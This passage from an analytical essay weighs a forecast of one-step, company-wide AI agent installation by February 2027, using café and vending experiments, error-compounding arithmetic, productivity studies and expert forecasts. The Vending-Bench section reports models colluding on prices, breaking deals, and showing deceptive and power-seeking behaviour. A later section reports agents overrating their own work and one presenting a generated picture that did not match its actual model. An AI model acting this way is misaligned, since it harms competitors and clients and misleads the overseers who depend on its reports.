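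An agent named Mona runs a café in Stockholm. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that in its first week of ordering, Mona bought 120 eggs, though the café has no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes were spoiling, it also ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. Mona apparently lacked the baristas' knowledge of what was in the kitchen. Staff at a software company have plenty of similar knowledge, such as which features customers actually use.

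These experiments have no comparison group, such as a second Andon Market with the same budget and a human manager. Many shops run by people also lose money in their first months, so the scheduling errors and the eggs are better evidence about the agents than the losses are.

### A simulated year in business

Simulations allow fairer comparisons between models. In Vending-Bench 2, which Andon Labs also created, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that each model's score is the average of five runs, that some suppliers act in bad faith, and that the work takes many millions of tokens. No context window in ordinary use holds that much text, so the agent has to rely on notes and summaries of its earlier decisions.

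In a version from the summer of 2026, three models ran competing vending machines on the same street and could email each other under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models began to coordinate their prices once they learned they would be competing. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

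So the agents could keep a simple business going for a year, which had seemed difficult after the early office shop. But a real company could be prosecuted in many countries if its agents agreed on prices with its competitors, and its year-end balance wouldn't show the problem.

More capable models do not reliably behave better either. Andon Labs had found deceptive and power-seeking behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and considered Opus 4.8 an improvement. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls Fable 5 a step back towards the earlier models, and describes how the model's reasoning justifies conduct that its maker would not want. Fable 5 also nearly doubled Opus 4.8's score on the Remote Labor Index. A vendor that replaced Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 inside a company's harness would have given the company a more capable but less honest system, possibly overnight. The company would need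 to test its agents again after every such change.

### Why long tasks fail

Small failure rates compounded over the five steps of the invoice request, and they compound more over longer tasks. Suppose an agent closes a company's books each month in 50 steps, such as matching payments to invoices and converting foreign currencies. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, a 99% success rate per step gives correct books about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), and a 99.9% rate gives them about 95% of the time.

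| Steps in the task | 99% success per step | 99.9% success per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% |
| 1,000 | Less than 0.01% | 37% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time looks excellent in a ten-step demonstration, which it usually completes without a mistake. But it will fail most 200-step tasks unless something corrects its errors.

Checking and retrying can do that. Suppose software checks each step, detects 90% of the errors and has the agent repeat any step that fails. Of every 1,000 first attempts, 10 are wrong, and the check detects 9 of them. The agent almost always gets those right the next time, so about 1 error in 1,000 steps remains, about the same as if the agent made a tenth as many errors without a check. The chance of closing the books correctly rises from 61% to about 95%.

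This works only for errors the check can detect. Suppose half of the agent's errors come from using last month's exchange rate. The totals still balance, so the check passes them every time, and the agent never repeats the step. Even if the check catches every other kind of error, 0.5% of the steps go wrong unnoticed, and the chance of correct books is about 78% (0.995⁵⁰), however many retries are allowed. Later steps also use the wrong figures, so an error in step 4 may have spread to the tax estimate by step 40.

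Assuming that errors are independent can make agents look better or worse than they are. In 100 jobs of 50 steps each, a 1% error rate produces about 50 errors. These would spoil about 40 of the jobs if they were scattered at random, but only one if they all fell in the same unusually difficult job. The Remote Labor Index contains some evidence that errors cluster, because the agents' success rate does not fall on projects that took people longer. Agents finish some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours, yet cannot do some quick jobs, such as transcribing a piece of music. Retrying also helps little when an agent lacks the skill for a job, whereas it would help more if errors were independent.

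### Agents as judges of their own work

The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to overrate their own work, so it added a second agent to its harness as a critic. The critic opens the files and compares them with the brief, and the first agent revises its work until the critic accepts it or the budget runs out. This improved the results.

But a critic can also accept too much. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to accept about as much of the earlier models' work as people did. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's products, whereas people accepted 6.25%, so even if it accepted everything that people did, about two-thirds of its acceptances were wrong. For Opus 4.8, the judge accepted 18.8% and people accepted 8.33%, so more than half of its acceptances were wrong.

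One of GPT-5.5's projects shows why. For a bathroom redesign, the client wanted a floor plan, furniture options and realistic pictures. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model of the room but made the attractive picture with an image generator. Anyone who opened the model could see that it did not match the picture, but opening it requires skill with 3D software, which both the judge and the agent lacked.

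The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a vendor could use a similar judge to tell whether a new version is better. But a company that used it to decide which products to send to clients would send out a lot of bad work. Newer models may be better judges, but the work they judge is also becoming more convincing.

Some jobs avoid this difficulty because ordinary software can check the result, such as whether a bank balance matches the ledger or a program passes its tests. A business could give its agents those jobs first and have people check the rest. Brand and Burnham expect something like this, with workers spending less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

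### What programmers' extra output achieved

Agents have gone further in programming than in other office work, so programming offers the best evidence on whether more output produces better results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests per engineer.

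The developers' average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The pull requests also became larger, and the additional ones included more new features and repairs, so the developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes they later reversed did not increase.

The timing of the gain is particularly relevant to a one-click installation. A developer's output rose by only about 12% when they started using AI, and took around nine months of use to double. Some of the later growth may have come from better models released during those months, and the study can't separate their effect from that of longer use. Either way, access alone accounted for a small part of the gain, even though the company paid for unlimited use and encouraged experiments.

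Adopting AI also raised output more in newer software projects. The gain was 44% in projects the company had started since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, too little to distinguish from no effect. Established companies have a lot of old software. Newer projects also used more modern programming tools, so age may not fully explain the difference.

Other people had to absorb the extra work. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The steady rate of reversals suggests that quality did not collapse, but reversals reveal only the faults that somebody noticed. The study did not measure the value of the added code. Spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, to $856 per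 developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

A larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), examined more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Using every kind of tool, including agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects by 50%, and the number of releases (finished versions that users can install) by 30%.

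For example, suppose a release takes ten days of writing code and ten days of reviewing, testing and preparing it for users. If agents cut the writing to one day, the release takes 11 days instead of 20. The company writes code ten times as fast but can release only 82% more often, and even instant coding would only double its releases.

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. The higher this number, the more easily a company can replace one with the other. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The estimate is close to zero, which means that extra AI-written code is of limited use without more human effort to review and release it.

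Wells could fairly cite this result in support of his product. A company AI harness is supposed to cover every function, and if agents also did the reviewing, testing and marketing, those later stages would no longer hold up the first. Demirer says in an MIT Sloan article that AI tools can resolve such bottlenecks as long as the process does not depend on technical or institutional knowledge. A large part of many companies' work would fall under that exception, including work that depends on the sales director's unrecorded promise.

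A company's growth also depends on customers, which a harness doesn't control. Andon Market had a full-time AI manager, but its shop was empty. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four large online marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The additional apps may have been poor, or people may have needed longer to find them. The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits could be larger. Still, a chief executive who expects twice as much code to bring in twice as many customers has little evidence for it.

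### Dependable work and superintelligence

If a company gave Fable 5.2 a hundred jobs like those in the Remote Labor Index, it could expect clients to accept about 41 of the results and reject the other 59. That is useful if the company can easily check the work and redo the failures, but the strong reading requires more dependable work. Agents in the index get a complete brief, so also having to search a real company's records would probably lower the score.

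The best argument for the strong reading comes from work that software can check, such as reconciling accounts, repairing code with good tests and updating records. An agent can retry these tasks until it succeeds, so an installed system might become dependable quite quickly. A harness could also send every other task to an employee. That would be a valuable product, but it would fall short of the strong reading, which covers the whole business, because employees would still do a good part of the work.

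The results don't justify the word "superintelligence" in its usual sense either. The index compares agents with competent freelancers, not the best people in each field, and the 41.3% includes ties. The results also don't show an agent that beats people throughout a single function, which is roughly what Wells seems to mean by the word. Managing a shop is one function, and the agents doing it needed people to point out that 120 eggs were of little use to a café without a stove.

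However, the index compares the agent with a specialist on each project. An architect who can draw a floor plan usually can't also animate an advertisement, arrange a song and model an engagement ring, so hardly anyone could match the specialists on 41% of the projects. Fable 5.2 probably has a broader range of skills than any person a company could hire, but the company would still get better work from the freelancer on most of the projects.

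## How the prediction compares with other forecasts

Hardly anyone else has forecast a one-step installation of agents across a company. The closest forecasts are about how capable AI will become, which products vendors will sell, and how much work companies will hand over to AI. These things can happen years apart, so forecasts of them can give different dates and all be right. For example, an insurer could buy a company-wide agent system in February 2027, use it mostly to draft letters until models matched its best underwriters in 2030, and take until 2038 to reorganise around it.

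### Forecasts of expert-level AI

In July 2025, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, said on the Limitless Podcast that there was a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, by 2040. He changed his mind in autumn 2026. In his 13 November essay, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. He expects it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible.

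Models' progress in mathematics did much to persuade Patel. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that models are even better suited to AI research, because a laboratory can measure whether a change makes training more efficient without a theory of why. He expects other fields to follow quickly once AI does that research.

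This gives little support to a February deadline. The effect of a price cut takes longer to measure than the effect of a change to a training run. Eleven days after the essay, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel also called it "totally wrong" to look at a system like GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar work. He thinks models still lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive.

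One figure in Patel's essay gives Wells's prediction more support. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. So agents can take on a large part of a company's work in six months. But Anthropic builds the model and employs people who know how to use it, so it is about the easiest company for agents to spread through.

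Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower change. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion of 27 November, his median date for full automation is 2040. He gives a 10–20% chance that AI will speed up its own development enough in the next three years to surpass every human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts that chance above 50%. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimates a 1 in 3 chance within a year, unless somebody slows development down.

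Erdil seems to have shortened his estimate too. Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* is a transcript of a 2025 interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu, although the title may simplify their views.

None of these four forecasters has called expert-level AI more likely than not by February 2027. They could still accept the strong reading of Wells's prediction, which requires only agents as good as competent employees. Ioannis Antonoglou's estimate of "maybe a decade or two decades" for the use of AI is compatible with both Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040.

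### Microsoft's 12 to 18 months

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, has made the forecast closest to the strong reading. In an interview with the Financial Times, he said he expected human-level performance on "most, if not all" professional tasks. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes the full sentence, in which he predicted that AI would fully automate "most of those tasks" within 12 to 18 months and named lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff. His forecast was narrower than the headline of Angelo (2026), *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, published in Fortune on 13 February, which has "all white-collar work" automated within 18 months.

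The deadline therefore falls between mid-February 2027, a few days before Wells's, and mid-August. Fortune's *Future of Work* page shows the article listed again on 16 May, but counting from that date would wrongly give November.

Suleyman's forecast about AI's capability is doubtful but not absurd, given how fast test scores have risen. His forecast about its use looks very unlikely even by August, because only about a fifth of US businesses were using AI at all in the first half of 2026. He also predicted that creating a model would become as easy as writing a blog, so that every institution could have AI designed for its needs. That is close to Wells's idea, but Suleyman gave no date.

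Other executives had become more cautious by June. Newport reports in *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs?* that Sam Altman was "delighted" to be wrong about a "jobs apocalypse". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had suggested that AI would automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, but was now talking about it automating large parts of jobs.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

The best-known forecast about workplace agents is Altman's from January 2025. He thought that agents might start to "join the workforce" that year and make a real difference to what companies produce, according to the extract in Marginal Revolution's *The Intelligence Revolution* (2025). The same month, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia spoke of agents as already part of the workforce, saying "AI agents are the new digital workforce" (Fortune, 2025).

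A year later the writer Cal Newport reviewed these claims in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* He also recalled that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, had expected ChatGPT to start doing things in the real world in 2025, such as filling in paperwork and booking hotels. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, had announced a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. Newport concluded that none of this happened. In one of his examples, ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu.

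That judgment is a little harsh, because OpenAI did release an agent that could act on websites, as Weil predicted, and Newport himself calls the coding agents of the period impressively adept. But outside programming, agents changed very little of what companies produced in 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that "Decade of the Agent" would be more accurate than the year of the agent.

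Analysts made forecasts in both directions. In June 2025 the research firm Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor risk controls. Gartner Japan still cited the figure at a conference on 26 August 2026, according to DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026).

The forecast has a year to run, and the interim evidence is hard to interpret. Hale (2026), in *'Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data'*, reports a finding that over half of firms have abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. But that figure counts firms, not projects, and it covers every kind of AI. If 100 firms had ten projects each and 60 of them dropped one, only 6% of all the projects would have been cancelled.

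Gartner could be right about mass cancellations while agents keep spreading through large firms, so the cancellations would not show that agents had failed. A company that can build an agent in an afternoon will try more of them and throw more away. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

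Gartner (2025) made a second forecast that falls due on 31 December 2026. In August 2025 it predicted that 40% of business applications would include agents for specific tasks by then, up from less than 5%. Later in the same press release, it gave the figure as "up to 40%", which would be correct even if the share were only 10%. Two months earlier, Gartner had predicted that 33% of business applications would include agentic AI by 2028, so it had either become far more optimistic or was counting different things. The result will depend heavily on what counts as an agent. Gartner also warned that many vendors were relabelling ordinary assistants and chatbots as agents, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of agent vendors were genuine.

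Gartner's forecast is the closest to Wells's. Gartner expects networks of agents to work together across several applications and business functions by 2028, between ten months and almost two years after Wells's deadline. Companies are still far from this. *International report shows only a quarter of companies are scaling AI successfully* (Kitson, 2026) describes a Gartner survey of 1,303 respondents, which found that only 22% of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or adopted an AI-first approach. *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity* (Moore, 2026) reports that only 3% say they have met their goals for productivity and savings.

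Companies have also been poor at predicting the effects of AI on themselves. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. In 2026, about half that share reported a reduction, and 39% expected one within the next year.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

Forecasts of what models can do, by contrast, have often been too slow. METR, an evaluation group, measures the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. A lecturer in MIT CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days* extrapolated METR's trend, a doubling about every seven months, and predicted that models would reach tasks of a full day's work in early 2027. Models reached 12-hour tasks in early 2026, about a year earlier.

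The METR researcher Ajeya Cotra knew the trend well but still underestimated it. In January 2026, her median forecast for AI agents' time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she called her software forecasts "much too conservative". According to *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months*, the time horizon had risen from about 5 hours to 12 in ten weeks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar underestimate. The models of late 2025 beat the author's expectations, and Claude Opus 4.6 then beat the revised ones.

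The sample is small, and people tend to remember the most striking misses. Still, forecasters seem to have underestimated models on tasks that software can check and overestimated companies' ability to use them. The strong reading of Wells's prediction depends on rapid use, so the poor record of forecasts of rapid use counts against it. The weak reading depends mainly on what a vendor decides to sell, and a vendor can make such a forecast come true by releasing the product, as OpenAI did in 2025.

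### Forecasters who sell what they predict

Altman, Benioff, Huang and Suleyman all lead businesses that profit when companies buy AI, and Wells has a more mixed interest in company-wide automation. These interests make their forecasts less informative, though not necessarily false, because each of them might have made the same forecast whether or not it was true.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that company-wide agents will work well within a year, and that a vendor would predict success 90% of the time if they were going to work and 80% of the time if they weren't. The vendor's prediction should then raise the estimate only from 20% to 22%. If an outsider would also predict success 90% of the time if the agents were going to work, but only 20% of the time if they weren't, the outsider's prediction should raise the estimate from 20% to 53%.

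Vendors know things that outsiders don't, including what they plan to release, so their forecasts about their own products deserve more weight than their forecasts about what customers will do with them. Gartner (2025) surveyed marketing-technology leaders with agents in trials or in use and found that 45% thought vendors' agents fell short of the promised business performance.

Analysts also have something to sell. When Gartner made its 40% forecast for business applications, it told software executives they had three to six months to settle their strategy for agents, and pointed them to its own reports and conferences.

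### A version that could be scored

Altman wrote that agents "may" join the workforce, which would have been true even if the chance had been 5%. Readers later disagreed about what joining meant. Summarizer's *Definition of Agentic Success*, an automated summary of an online discussion, reports that some thought agents had to replace people, while others thought helping people was enough.

Supporters of Wells's prediction could similarly defend it after several different outcomes. If a vendor puts the word "superintelligence" on an installation button, they could say he was right. If vendors sell only personal agents that are on by default, they could call that the same thing in a different form. If the product arrives in May, they could say he was wrong only about the date. If nothing arrives, they could say the technology was ready but the vendors were afraid of lawsuits.

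Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* deals with a comparable problem, because Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027 without defining it precisely. The author defined it clearly enough that the prediction could be proved wrong, gave it about a 6% chance, and wished that Anthropic had also made predictions for the years leading up to 2027.

The weak reading of Wells's claim needs the same treatment, with exact terms for its three conditions. By the end of 24 February 2027, at least one vendor will have on sale a product that meets all of them:

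- Any business with at least 50 employees in the vendor's home country can buy it, without an invitation or a waiting list. A sales call is allowed, because the prediction concerns installation.
- It gives agents in at least three departments the same company records, permissions and goals. Agents that employees have to create one by one do not count.
- The vendor states publicly that a customer can install it across the company in a single step.

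Two people with no stake in the outcome would save the vendors' pages on 25 February and judge the result. A third would settle any disagreement. Whether a vendor uses the word "superintelligence" would not affect the result.

The strong reading needs a second test, with results due on 24 August 2027. Someone independent of the vendor would randomly choose 30 businesses that had installed the product by the end of March. At least half would have to report that agents were working in most of their departments within a week, without help from the vendor's engineers, and that staff corrected fewer than 5% of the agents' tasks over the next three months. The 5% threshold is arbitrary, but it has to be set before anyone knows the results.

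Finding the 30 businesses might be difficult if the vendor refused to name its customers. Payment records could help by showing who bought the product, but they wouldn't show whether it worked. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Ramp AI Index, which is based on such payments, with other measures. The index counts a US business as an adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product, and 55.9% of the businesses in its sample were adopters in September 2026.

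Wells would also have to give a probability, since his wording fits 70% as well as 99%. Probability forecasts are often scored with the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A 99% forecast would score 0.0001 if Wells were right and 0.98 if he were wrong, while a 70% forecast would score 0.09 or 0.49. A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because unlikely things happen, but a record of 50 forecasts would show whether the ones he put at 70% came true about 70% of the time.

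It would also help to check the prediction earlier, on 5 January 2027. A company-wide product that went from trial to default in 50 days, as dots did, would have to be available to customers as a trial by then.
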